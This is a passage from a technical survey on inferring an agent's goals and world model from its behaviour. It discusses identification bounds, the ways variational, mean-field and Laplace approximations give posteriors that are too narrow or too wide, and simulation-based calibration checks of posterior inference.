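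The observer cannot rule out A mainly because 60% of patients had a blood pressure other than 1 in training. If blood pressure had been 1 for 90% of patients, with the same success rates among them, the lower bound on the preference for B would be $0.9 - 0.45 - 0.1 = 0.35$, and the observer could rule out A.

Bellot and colleagues also vary their assumptions. The bounds tighten if the agent is grounded in several environments. They loosen to −0.55 and −0.88 if the agent's beliefs may differ from the real frequencies by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between distributions. These figures are the lowest among random samples, so the true minimum may be lower. If the agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the real outcome is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but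 not what, both bounds fall to −1 and the training data do not help predict the agent's choice.

### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a world model from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks. This looks like the opposite of Bellot and colleagues' conclusion, but here the observer gives the agent goals and looks at its first action, rather than only watching it.

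Suppose the observer wants to know how likely the agent is to clear a pit when it jumps. The observer offers the agent two goals over ten jumps, to clear the pit at most $r$ times or to clear it more than $r$ times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.8, the best choice is "more than" when $r$ is 7, which succeeds 68% of the time, and "at most" when $r$ is 8, which succeeds 62% of the time. If the agent switches between these two values of $r$, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more jumps would narrow this range.

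The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal of up to $n$ successive steps with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability of success. If $p$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Long goals matter more than reliability, because even an agent with a high failure rate reveals an accurate model if $n$ is large enough. Rare events are harder to estimate, and if $p$ is 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is almost five times as large as $p$. Agents that care only about the next step reveal nothing about the probabilities, since Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves optimally whatever the probabilities are.

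Few real agents meet a guarantee that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error. The average error was still low and fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half for agents that randomise. Otherwise the agent could always choose between the two goals with equal probability and reveal nothing about its world model. The extension to hidden states is of limited use because its goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. Cifuentes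 points out that the best policy is then to move mostly at random after the first choice, and that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

The two results are compatible because they concern different knowledge. Richens and colleagues recover the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the medical example, these are the probabilities of each combination of blood pressure and outcome after each treatment, and they are the same in both models. Grounding gives Bellot's observer these probabilities from the start, so recovering them perfectly would leave the bounds at −0.4 and −0.8. The observer still wouldn't know how blood pressure affects the outcome. Richens and colleagues say their method can't recover causal relations between variables that occur at the same time. They also cite an earlier proof that an agent which adapts to enough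 changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. An agent can therefore be good at many goals in one environment without the knowledge it would need in another.

The recovered model also describes the real environment, not necessarily the agent's beliefs about it. To recover the beliefs, the observer must assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model. The procedure then returns that world model with the same error bound, even if it is wrong about the environment.

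### A range or a ranking

Bellot's result needs no prior and shows only that the agent's preference for B over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. A posterior would also give how likely each value in that range is, but in this case those probabilities would have to come from the prior.

One observer thinks that, for each of the three patient types the drug affects, the agent is equally likely to expect a good or a bad outcome from either treatment. This observer's exact posterior gives a 66% chance that the agent prefers B, 11% that it prefers A and 23% that it is indifferent. A second observer thinks that, for these patients, the agent is 90% likely to expect a good outcome from A and 10% likely to expect one from B. The second observer's posterior gives an 89% chance that the agent prefers A. Both observers calculated correctly from the same data, and observing more patients without the drug would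 not bring their posteriors any closer.

A credible interval can also exclude models that fit perfectly. The first observer's smallest 90% range of preferences runs from −0.2 to 0.6, which leaves out −0.4, the value in the second of Bellot's two models. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that, in large samples, Bayesian intervals typically leave out part of the set of values that the data allow, while frequentist confidence sets, which are designed to cover the true value whatever it is, extend beyond that set.

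Still, the ranking is useful if the prior is good. In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), Gustafson compared the posterior with a flat distribution over the range the data allow. In a model of a clinical trial where some patients ignore their assigned treatment, the posterior typically gave the true value about 12% more probability density. In a model of how genes and environment interact, the figure was 21%. These gains are averages over cases drawn from the same prior the posterior used, so they measure the benefit only when the prior is correct.

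Economists have developed a compromise, which *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) credits to Giacomini and Kitagawa. It uses an ordinary posterior for whatever the data can determine and every possible prior for the rest. With unlimited data on the medical agent, this method would put the probability that the agent prefers B anywhere from 0 to 100%. With limited data, the observer might be 80% sure that the lower bound on the preference for B is above zero, and could then report a probability of at least 80% that the agent prefers B without choosing a prior over the models that fit. The method also shows how much of an ordinary posterior comes from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that in some economic applications, much of the posterior's apparent information came from the part of the prior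 that data cannot revise.

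## Why approximate posteriors come out too narrow

The limits described so far apply even to an observer who computes the exact posterior. Observers often use an approximation because sampling can be slow. On control tasks, it took hours where a variational method took minutes. The faster methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and they can make an observer confident about parts of a goal for which the behaviour provided no evidence.

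### What variational inference minimises

Variational inference takes a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches it for the member $q$ that is closest to the exact posterior $p$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid \text{behaviour})\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown goal or belief. The average is over $q$, which makes the measure lopsided. Values of $\theta$ to which $q$ gives no probability add nothing to the divergence, however likely they are under $p$. Values that are likely under $q$ and nearly impossible under $p$ add a lot.

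Suppose the exact posterior gives 49.5% to the coin, 49.5% to the right-hand end and 1% to some third goal. A $q$ that puts everything on the coin has a divergence of 0.70, while a $q$ that gives each goal one third has a divergence of 0.91. Minimizing the divergence therefore favors a $q$ that ignores a goal with a probability of 49.5% over one that gives a probability of one third to a goal that should have 1%.

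The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, is popular because it is easy to compute. Bayes' rule splits $\log p(\theta \mid \text{behaviour})$ into the log-likelihood, the log-prior and $-\log p(\text{behaviour})$. The last term is the same for every approximation $q$, so the algorithm, like MCMC, never has to compute it. Neural networks that learn from simulations to output a posterior are also fast and usually minimise a different objective, but they can be overconfident too.

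### Two reward weights

An agent repeatedly chooses between coins and gems, and its reward function gives them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The observer's priors for the two weights are independent normal distributions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The choices reveal how much more the agent values one than the other, but not how much it values the two in total. We treat the choices as a single measurement of $w_1 - w_2$ with a normal error of variance 0.1, so that the posterior is exactly normal.

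The easiest way to combine the prior and the measurement is to add their precision matrices, which are the inverses of covariance matrices. The prior contributes 1 to each diagonal entry. The measurement contributes $1/0.1 = 10$ to each diagonal entry and $-10$ to the others. The posterior precision $\Lambda$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are therefore

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & -10 \\ -10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda^{-1} = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10 \\ 10 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

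Each weight has an exact variance of 11/21, or about 0.52, and the correlation between them is 10/11, so if the agent values coins highly, it probably values gems highly too.

The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent. If $q$ is normal with variances $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$, the part of the divergence that depends on the variances is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl(\Lambda_{ii}\,\psi_i - \log \psi_i\bigr)$$

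The off-diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ drop out because the weights have no covariance under $q$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\psi_i = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$, which is 1/11, or about 0.09. The mean of $q$ equals the exact mean, so only the width is wrong. A nominal 90% interval for the coin weight extends 0.50 on either side of the mean, but the true weight varies around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.72, so the interval contains it 51% of the time.

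A wider $q$ with the correct variance of 11/21 for each weight would put much of its probability where the weights differ widely, which the measurement has nearly ruled out. Its divergence would be 3.9, compared with 0.88 for the narrow $q$.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that for any normal posterior, the mean-field variance of a component never exceeds its exact variance. If any components are correlated, at least one variance is too small. With two weights and a correlation of $\rho$, the mean-field variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the exact one, so a weak correlation shrinks it only slightly. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the variance by 9%, while the correlation of 10/11 in the example reduces it by 83%.

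### Where the missing variance goes

Ormerod, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Moment Propagation*, explain the shortfall with the law of total variance (in a more general form that covers several quantities at once):

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(w_1 \mid w_2)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[w_1 \mid w_2]\bigr)$$

The first term, 1/11, is the uncertainty about coins that would remain if the observer learned the exact weight of gems. The second, 100/231, is the uncertainty about coins that comes from not knowing the weight of gems. They add up to 11/21. A mean-field algorithm updates each weight using only the average values of the others, so it keeps only the first term.

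The loss can be much larger for quantities that change over time, such as an agent's belief about how dangerous a corridor is. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, studied a quantity that at each step equals $\lambda$ times its previous value plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Before any evidence arrives, its exact variance is $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$, but an approximation that treats the time steps as independent gives $\sigma^2/(1+\lambda^2)$. For $\lambda = 0.99$ that is about a hundredth of the exact value, and the approximation's 90% interval contains only 13% of the exact distribution's probability. The more strongly each step depends on the last, the worse the approximation and the smaller its variance relative to the exact one. Turner and colleagues point out that one would want a worse approximation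 to show more uncertainty.

A low divergence does not rule out overly narrow intervals either. Margossian and Saul consider components that all have the same correlation with each other. As the number of components grows, the divergence per component shrinks to zero, but the ratio of each approximate variance to the exact variance approaches a constant below one. With a correlation of 0.5, that constant is one half, and 90% intervals cover about 76%.

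### The sum and the difference

The observer may care less about the separate coin and gem weights than about combinations of them. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ predicts further choices between a coin and a gem, while the sum $w_1 + w_2$ predicts whether the agent will run through a hazard to collect both. The behaviour contains no information about the sum, so the sum's exact posterior variance equals its prior variance, 2. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so their variances add, giving the sum a variance of 2/11.

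The table gives the variances after one measurement of the difference, and the coverage of 90% intervals after 1, 10 and 100 measurements.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Coverage after 1 | Coverage after 10 | Coverage after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either weight | 11/21 | 1/11 | 51% | 18% | 6% |
| Sum | 2 | 2/11 | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| Difference | 2/21 | 2/11 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

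After $n$ measurements, the mean-field variance of the sum is $2/(1+10n)$. It falls towards zero as the observer watches more choices, even though those choices provide no information about the sum. A robot that stops asking for demonstrations once its posterior is narrow enough would always stop eventually, without having learned anything about this part of the goal.

The difference has the opposite error, because its mean-field variance is nearly twice the exact one and its intervals are therefore too wide. This makes the problem hard to notice. An observer who checks the posterior by predicting more choices between coins and gems will find that 90% intervals are right 98% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the method is cautious.

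Using the correct variance of 11/21 for each weight would still give the wrong variances for the sum and the difference. Under independence, both would be 22/21, which is about half the exact value for the sum and eleven times the exact value for the difference. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove a general version of this trade-off in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*. If the exact components are correlated, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution). For a normal posterior, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, and other divergences give different trade-offs.

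### Too wide where the data are

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the excess width of the difference is typical. They study linear regression, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. In the coin and gem example, the input for every observed choice is $(1, -1)$, and the prediction for another such choice is $w_1 - w_2$. They prove that if the noise is normal with known variance and the weights have independent normal priors with equal variance, the mean-field variance of the predictions, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact variance.

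This happens because the two methods average the same numbers differently. In the example, the exact variance is 1 along the direction of the sum and 1/21 along the direction of the difference. Each individual weight lies halfway between these directions, so its exact variance is their ordinary average, 11/21. Its mean-field variance is their harmonic mean, 1/11, which depends mostly on the smaller number. The mean-field approximation uses 1/11 in every direction, which is too small for the sum and too large for the difference.

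Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's principal directions, is always 1. In the example, these directions are the sum and the difference, and the two ratios are 1/11 and 21/11. If the approximation is slightly too narrow in many directions, it must be far too wide in a few others.

This can become extreme with many weights. Suppose the behaviour reveals one equally weighted combination of 1,024 reward weights instead of two, scaled so that its prior variance is still 2 and its exact posterior variance still 2/21. The mean-field variance of that combination is 1.96, so the observer seems to have learned almost nothing about it, though each individual weight's mean-field variance is 0.98, close to the exact 0.999. Odgers and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinitely many weights, the mean-field predictions in such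 a problem are as uncertain as they were before any data.

Their experiments show the same pattern in less artificial problems. They fitted a wavy curve with 16 bell-shaped basis functions and then with 1,024. The exact posterior hardly changed, but the mean-field intervals matched it with 16 functions and were far too wide with 1,024. On standard regression datasets, mean-field predictions were closest to the exact ones when the researchers narrowed the posterior for test points resembling the training data. Points outside the training range always needed less narrowing, and often needed widening instead.

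For a normal posterior, the usual claim that mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty is therefore true of individual weights, but not of every combination of them. Combinations that the data determine well tend to come out too wide, and combinations that the data leave open come out too narrow. An observer who has watched an agent only on its training levels can expect predictions for similar levels to be too cautious, and predictions for levels that depend on an untested part of the goal to be too confident.

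The theorem applies to an average over training inputs, so uncertainty estimates for individual predictions can still be too narrow. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) finds that mean-field intervals can err in either direction. They cover more than exact intervals when one parameter of the problem is negative, and not otherwise.

### Skewed posteriors and the Laplace approximation

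Real choices don't give an exactly normal posterior, so the theorem that no single variance comes out too large no longer holds. Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field approximations to five posteriors from applied statistics, with between 3 and 305 unknowns, and compared them with long MCMC runs. Some variances were too large, but in all five problems the variances were too small on average.

Another fast method, the Laplace approximation, finds the posterior's peak and measures how sharply the log-density curves there. Keck (2020), in *Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace*, defines it as a normal distribution centred on the peak, whose covariance is the negative inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. This keeps the correlations that a mean-field approximation discards, so it is exact in the coin and gem example. But for a network with a million weights, the full matrix has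 a trillion entries, so people often keep only its diagonal. In the example, that again gives each weight a variance of 1/11.

The Laplace approximation uses only the location and curvature of the posterior's peak, so it misses skew. Suppose the posterior density of an agent's rationality coefficient $\beta$ is proportional to $\beta e^{-\beta}$ for positive $\beta$. The peak is at 1 and the curvature there gives a variance of 1, but the exact mean and variance are both 2. The Laplace 90% interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64 and contains only 74% of the posterior probability. The rest lies entirely above the interval, because $\beta$ cannot be negative. If the observer applies the approximation to $\log \beta$ instead, the same evidence gives an interval for $\beta$ from 0.63 to 6.4, which contains 86%.

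In goal inference, an interval that omits high coefficients excludes the agents whose behaviour is most informative about their goals.

### Flat directions

Curvature is also a poor measure of width if the posterior is flat near its peak. A density proportional to $e^{-\theta^4}$ has no curvature at its peak, so the Laplace variance is infinite, although the exact variance is 0.34. Keck notes that the Laplace formula gives a valid covariance only if the log-density curves downwards in every direction, which is not true of every model. Behaviour gives no information about some directions, such as potential shaping, so all the curvature in those directions must come from the prior.

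Some flat directions are also curved. Behaviour determines only the product of the rationality coefficient and the scale of the rewards, so doubling one while halving the other fits the behaviour equally well, and the posterior is a curved ridge. A normal distribution extends in a straight line, so it matches the ridge only near the point where they touch. Taking logarithms of both quantities straightens the ridge, because the sum of the logarithms is known but their difference is not. A mean-field approximation then makes the same errors as in the coin and gem example, with the sum and the difference swapped.

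Observers who represent the reward function as a neural network face this problem on a larger scale. Odgers and colleagues cite earlier findings that a network's log-posterior is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few, and this structure makes mean-field predictions too wide near the data. They also cite evidence, consistent with their theory, that certain wide mean-field networks return to their prior predictions on familiar inputs and that mean-field networks are overconfident on some unfamiliar ones.

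In their own small test on neural networks, they trained one network with 16 units per layer and one with 512 on the same wavy data, and the larger one had much wider intervals. The test has no exact posterior for comparison, so it shows that width depends on network size but not that either width is wrong.

### Fitting one peak of several

In CoinRun, an observer might believe that an agent's reward is sparse, meaning that the agent is rewarded for reaching either the coin or the right-hand end, but not both. On training levels the two goals fit the agent's behaviour equally well, so the posterior for the reward weights has two peaks. A normal approximation usually fits only one of them. If the peaks are equally probable and far apart, the true goal is under the other peak half the time, so a 90% interval contains the true weights only 45% of the time. With three such peaks, it contains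 them 30% of the time.

The approximation fits one peak instead of stretching over both because this gives a lower KL divergence. Fitting one of two equal peaks gives a divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however far apart they are. A normal distribution centred between them has to put probability in the gap, where the posterior has almost none. If the peaks are ten standard deviations apart, the best such distribution has a divergence of 3.3. When Margossian and Saul tested a two-peak posterior, the fit collapsed onto one peak. The generalised variance was too small by a factor of about 21 per unknown, compared with at most 1.4 in the five applied problems.

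Laplace and variational approximations can fit different peaks when the peaks are unequal. Suppose one peak holds 20% of the probability with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another holds 80% with a standard deviation of 1. The narrow peak is 2.5 times as high, so a Laplace approximation at the highest point gives a 90% interval that contains 18% of the probability. The best variational fit is to the broad peak, and its 90% interval contains 72%. But both methods usually search from a starting point, and either can stop at the nearest peak.

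Many of the peaks in a neural network's posterior represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of ten units has $10! \approx 3.6$ million equivalent arrangements. An approximation that covers only one of them loses nothing. It becomes overconfident only if the peaks it misses correspond to different reward functions. The observer cannot determine this by counting peaks in the weights, and has to compare the rewards or behaviour that each peak implies.

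### With unlimited data

For many problems, more data bring the exact posterior close to a normal distribution, which removes the errors due to skew but not those due to assuming independence. Wang and Titterington raised this issue early, in *Inadequacy of interval estimates corresponding to variational Bayesian approximations* (2005), and Wang and Blei later proved a general result in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes* (2018).

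Their theorem has three main conditions. The prior must give positive density to values around the true one, enough data must distinguish the true value from all others, and the log-likelihood must become approximately quadratic near the truth. The last two apply to the likelihood as variational inference approximates it, and the number of parameters must not grow with the data. The approximate posterior then closes in on the true value and becomes normal, but its precision matrix keeps only the diagonal of the correct one. (The paper's introduction says that this recovers the marginal variances, which is true only if the parameters are uncorrelated.)

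Coverage then usually settles below the stated level. Suppose each measurement of $w_1 - w_2$ came with a measurement of $w_1 + w_2$ whose error has a variance of 1. The exact and mean-field intervals for the coin weight would shrink at the same rate, and the mean-field interval's coverage would settle at 66%. Without those extra measurements, the data contain no information about the sum, so the theorem does not apply and coverage falls towards zero. The exact posterior's intervals reach the stated coverage under standard conditions (Liu and Li, 2025, *Bend to Mend*).

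In some models the approximation converges to the wrong value, and if an interval narrows around that value, its coverage goes to zero. Turner and colleagues used more than 10,000 simulated data points to estimate $\lambda$, the link between successive steps, and the variational estimates were too low throughout, often substantially. Variational inference maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and in their model the bound is tighter for small $\lambda$, which biases the estimate downward. Westling and McCormick (2019), in *Beyond prediction*, give conditions under which variational estimates converge to the true value, and warn that for some models and approximations they don't.

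The theorem also does not cover models whose number of parameters grows with the data, such as a reward function that adds a parameter for each newly visited state. *Sub-optimality of the Naive Mean Field approximation for proportional high-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) shows that mean-field intervals can miss their nominal 95% coverage when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. But *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) proves that mean-field inference recovers the distribution of individual parameters, on average, if the interactions between them are weak enough. Roughly, the sum of the squared interactions must grow more slowly than the number of parameters. The 1,024 reward weights interact weakly in this sense. Mean-field inference got their individual variances nearly right, but made the variance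 of the combination revealed by the behaviour about 20 times too large.

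## Checking a posterior by simulation

An observer can detect errors in an approximate posterior without knowing the exact one. In a simulation the observer sets the agent's goal, and so can compare the posterior with the true goal. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general test. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*. They added the word "checking" because simulation-based calibration (SBC) measures miscalibration but doesn't correct it.

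### The rank of the true value

The observer can use SBC, which has five steps, to check the posterior for the coin weight of the agent that chooses between coins and gems.

1. Draw a coin weight and a gem weight from the prior. These are the true values.
2. Simulate an agent with those weights and record its choices.
3. Run the inference method on the choices alone, and take 99 independent draws from the posterior it returns.
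4. Count how many of the 99 draws have a lower coin weight than the true one. This count is the rank of the true value, and it lies between 0 and 99. If some draws equal the true value, pick the rank at random from the tied positions.
5. Repeat this for many simulated agents, and test whether all 100 ranks occur equally often.

If the posterior is exact, the true weights of all simulated agents that make the same choices follow the posterior distribution. The true weight is therefore one more draw from the same distribution as the other 99, and it is equally likely to land in any position when the observer sorts all 100. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) describes this as a guessing game in which someone hides the true value among draws from an exact posterior, and no strategy can find it more often than chance.

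Ranks depend only on order, so the test works as well for a posterior that is skewed or has several peaks as for a bell-shaped one. Modrák and colleagues added a rule for ties, which extends the test to a posterior over a short list of goals.

One simulated agent isn't enough to check a posterior, as an example adapted from Talts and colleagues shows. A weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observer measures it once with an error variance of 1. The true weight is 0, but the measurement is 2.1. The exact posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so its central 80% interval misses the true weight. A faulty program that used 10 for both variances would give a standard deviation of 2.24, and its interval would contain the true weight, so the faulty program would look better in this one case.

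### Reading the histogram

Observers usually plot the ranks as a histogram, which should be flat. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value is often above or below most of the draws, so very low and very high ranks are too common and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the true value is near the middle of the draws too often, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. The histogram slopes upwards to the right if the estimates are too low, because the true value then exceeds most draws, and downwards if they are too high.

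The mean-field approximation for coins and gems produces two of these shapes at once. The table shows where the ranks fall after one measurement of the difference between the weights.

| Quantity ranked | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any quantity, exact posterior | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Coin weight | 30% | 8% | 30% | U |
| Sum of the weights | 35% | 6% | 35% | U |
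| Difference of the weights | 4% | 27% | 4% | Hump |

A U shape can also have other causes. Successive MCMC draws resemble each other, so they tend to cluster on one side of the true value even when the sampler is working properly. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent. They also produced a U shape by simulating data with a prior standard deviation of 10 but running the inference with a prior standard deviation of 1. The computation was correct for the prior used in the inference, so the U shape came from the mismatch between the two priors.

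Talts and colleagues tested a simple linear regression on 10,000 simulated datasets, with 100 posterior draws for each. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave flat histograms. An automatic variational method drastically underestimated the slope, so its main fault there was bias, not just a posterior that was too narrow.

Even a perfect method gives a slightly uneven histogram, so Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulated cases per bin and draw a band that should contain 99% of the random variation. Small errors are easier to see in a plot of the cumulative share of ranks minus the expected share. When they tested a fast approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, with 1,000 simulated datasets, every bar stayed inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed a slight bias.

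### A method that ignores the behaviour

An observer who ignores the behaviour and returns the prior gets a flat rank histogram and perfect coverage. Modrák and colleagues split the simulated datasets behind such a histogram into those with high and low average measurements. The ranks were strongly lopsided in both halves, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancelled exactly when the halves were combined.

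They solve this by ranking a quantity that depends on the behaviour as well as the goal. They recommend the joint likelihood, $p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal})$, as a default alongside the individual parameters. The true goal produced the behaviour, so it usually has a higher likelihood than a goal drawn from the prior. Draws from the exact posterior reflect the behaviour, so their likelihoods are typically as high as the true goal's and the ranks remain uniform.

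In the earlier example, the agent has two possible goals, each favouring a different action. The prior is even, the rationality coefficient is 1, and the observer sees five actions. The agent takes the action its goal favours 73% of the time. In 88% of cases it does so at least three times out of five, which gives the true goal the higher likelihood. In those cases, about half of the observer's draws from the prior are the true goal, which ties, and the other half are the wrong goal, which ranks lower. With ties broken at random, the true goal's likelihood therefore ranks in the upper half about 88% of the time instead of 50%. Twenty simulated agents will usually be enough to expose this observer, but only if the ranking uses likelihoods, because ranking the goals by their numbers, 1 and 2, would not reveal the error however many agents were simulated.

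Modrák and colleagues measured how quickly the likelihood reveals such errors in a model with two unknown means.

- With three data points, a method that returned the prior showed large discrepancies after just a handful of simulations.
- A method that ignored one of the three points took about 20 simulations to detect reliably.
- When the method ignored one point out of 20, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. The likelihood of the ignored point on its own revealed the problem relatively quickly.

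An observer who suspects that a program is dropping part of an agent's record could therefore rank the likelihood of each part separately.

The likelihood also detects missing correlations. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that had the correct distribution for each mean but treated the two means as independent. The posterior passed when they ranked the means individually. The joint likelihood was the first quantity to show serious problems, followed by the sum, difference and product of the means.

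But a test of the likelihood can't detect an error in a quantity that doesn't affect the likelihood. The choices between coins and gems depend only on the difference between the weights, so a method could infer the difference correctly, give far too narrow a posterior for the sum, and still pass. To detect that error, the observer has to rank the sum itself. The limitation is serious for goal inference, where potential shaping alone leaves one free number per state.

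Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one can reveal any error, but an observer who could calculate that ratio wouldn't need the test. In practice it makes sense to rank the quantities that the observer will use, such as the predicted action on an untested level. Testing more quantities makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent quantities, each tested at the 5% level, a correct method would fail at least one test 64% of the time.

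Like a coverage test, SBC needs to be used with a second measure. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) recommend choosing the sharpest of the well-calibrated methods, meaning the one with the smallest regions at any given level.

### Coverage of highest-density regions

Ranking one number at a time gives little information about the posterior as a whole, so observers often measure the expected coverage of the highest-density region, the smallest region that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. This region contains every value whose posterior density is above some threshold, and it may have several separate pieces.

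Falkiewicz and colleagues check whether the true value is inside the region without finding the region's boundary. They draw values from the posterior and compare their densities with the density at the true value. The true value is inside the 90% region if at least 10% of the draws have a lower density. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) describes this coverage test as a special case of SBC because the test ranks densities.

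If the observer plots coverage against the stated level for every level from 0 to 100%, a calibrated method gives a diagonal line. The curve lies below the diagonal if the method is overconfident and above it if the method is underconfident. A curve can also cross the diagonal, which means the method is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, so checking a single level isn't enough.

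Suppose that, given an agent's behaviour, the exact posterior for a reward weight has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observer replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$. Its standard deviation is 2.06, and its 90% interval, from −3.39 to 3.39, contains nearly all of both peaks. Its 50% interval, from −1.39 to 1.39, covers mostly the empty space between the peaks.

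| Stated level | Interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | ±0.66 | 0.4% |
| 50% | ±1.39 | 11% |
| 68% | ±2.05 | 54% |
| 80% | ±2.64 | 90% |
| 90% | ±3.39 | 99.7% |

The same approximation is extremely overconfident at 50% and underconfident at 90%, and the curve crosses the diagonal at about 74%. An observer who checked only 90% intervals would conclude that the approximation is underconfident. The true 50% region consists of two short intervals, from about −2.34 to −1.66 and from 1.66 to 2.34. Together they are half as long as the normal approximation's 50% interval and contain the true weight more than four times as often.

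The rank histogram also shows the problem. About 30% of the ranks fall in the second tenth, another 30% in the ninth, and only 0.2% in the middle two tenths combined, and the overall shape is neither a U nor a hump.

### Neural networks that return posteriors

Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulated pairs of true values and observations until it can return a posterior for any new observation. SBC then takes much less computation, because the observer doesn't have to run a new inference for each test case. The method would also suit goal inference, since the network could learn from simulated agents and wouldn't need a formula for the likelihood.

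Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested seven algorithms of this general kind, five of which use neural networks. The seven test problems ranged from a toy example to gravitational waves, with up to three unknowns each. Training budgets ran from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one reusable network, the researchers trained five networks at each budget and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new cases. The other methods have to start again for each observation, so the researchers repeated the whole inference for 300 observations. Evaluation on the common problems took an average of about 200 days of processor time for a reusable method and about 2,800 days for one of the others.

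Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem, so none can be trusted without a check. Overconfidence was generally worst with few simulations and in the methods that start again for each observation, but it also occurred with large simulation budgets. When Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same data, coverage was consistently higher than for a typical single network, although some averages were still overconfident. The seven problems aren't a random sample, so an observer can't use these results to estimate how often overconfidence occurs elsewhere.

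Regier (2026) explains one cause of overly narrow posteriors in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*. The usual training objective rewards the network for putting high density on the true values in the training set, and the network can raise that density without limit by narrowing its posteriors. Researchers prevent this by stopping training when performance on separate data gets worse. But the network learns both the centre and the width of its posteriors from the same examples. Its errors are smaller on those examples than on new ones, so the widths it learns are too small.

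In Regier's test with 200 unknowns, calibration got steadily worse throughout training, while the estimates of the posterior mean improved until the 337th pass through the data. The stopping rule selected the 278th pass, a compromise between the two. Across the synthetic problems, squared errors on new cases were up to 1.51 times the variance the standard method reported. If the errors were normal, a ratio of 1.51 would reduce the coverage of 90% intervals to 82%. Regier's alternative learns the widths from errors on examples not used to train the network that estimates the centre. Its ratio was within a few per cent of 1 in all cases but one, where it was 1.15.

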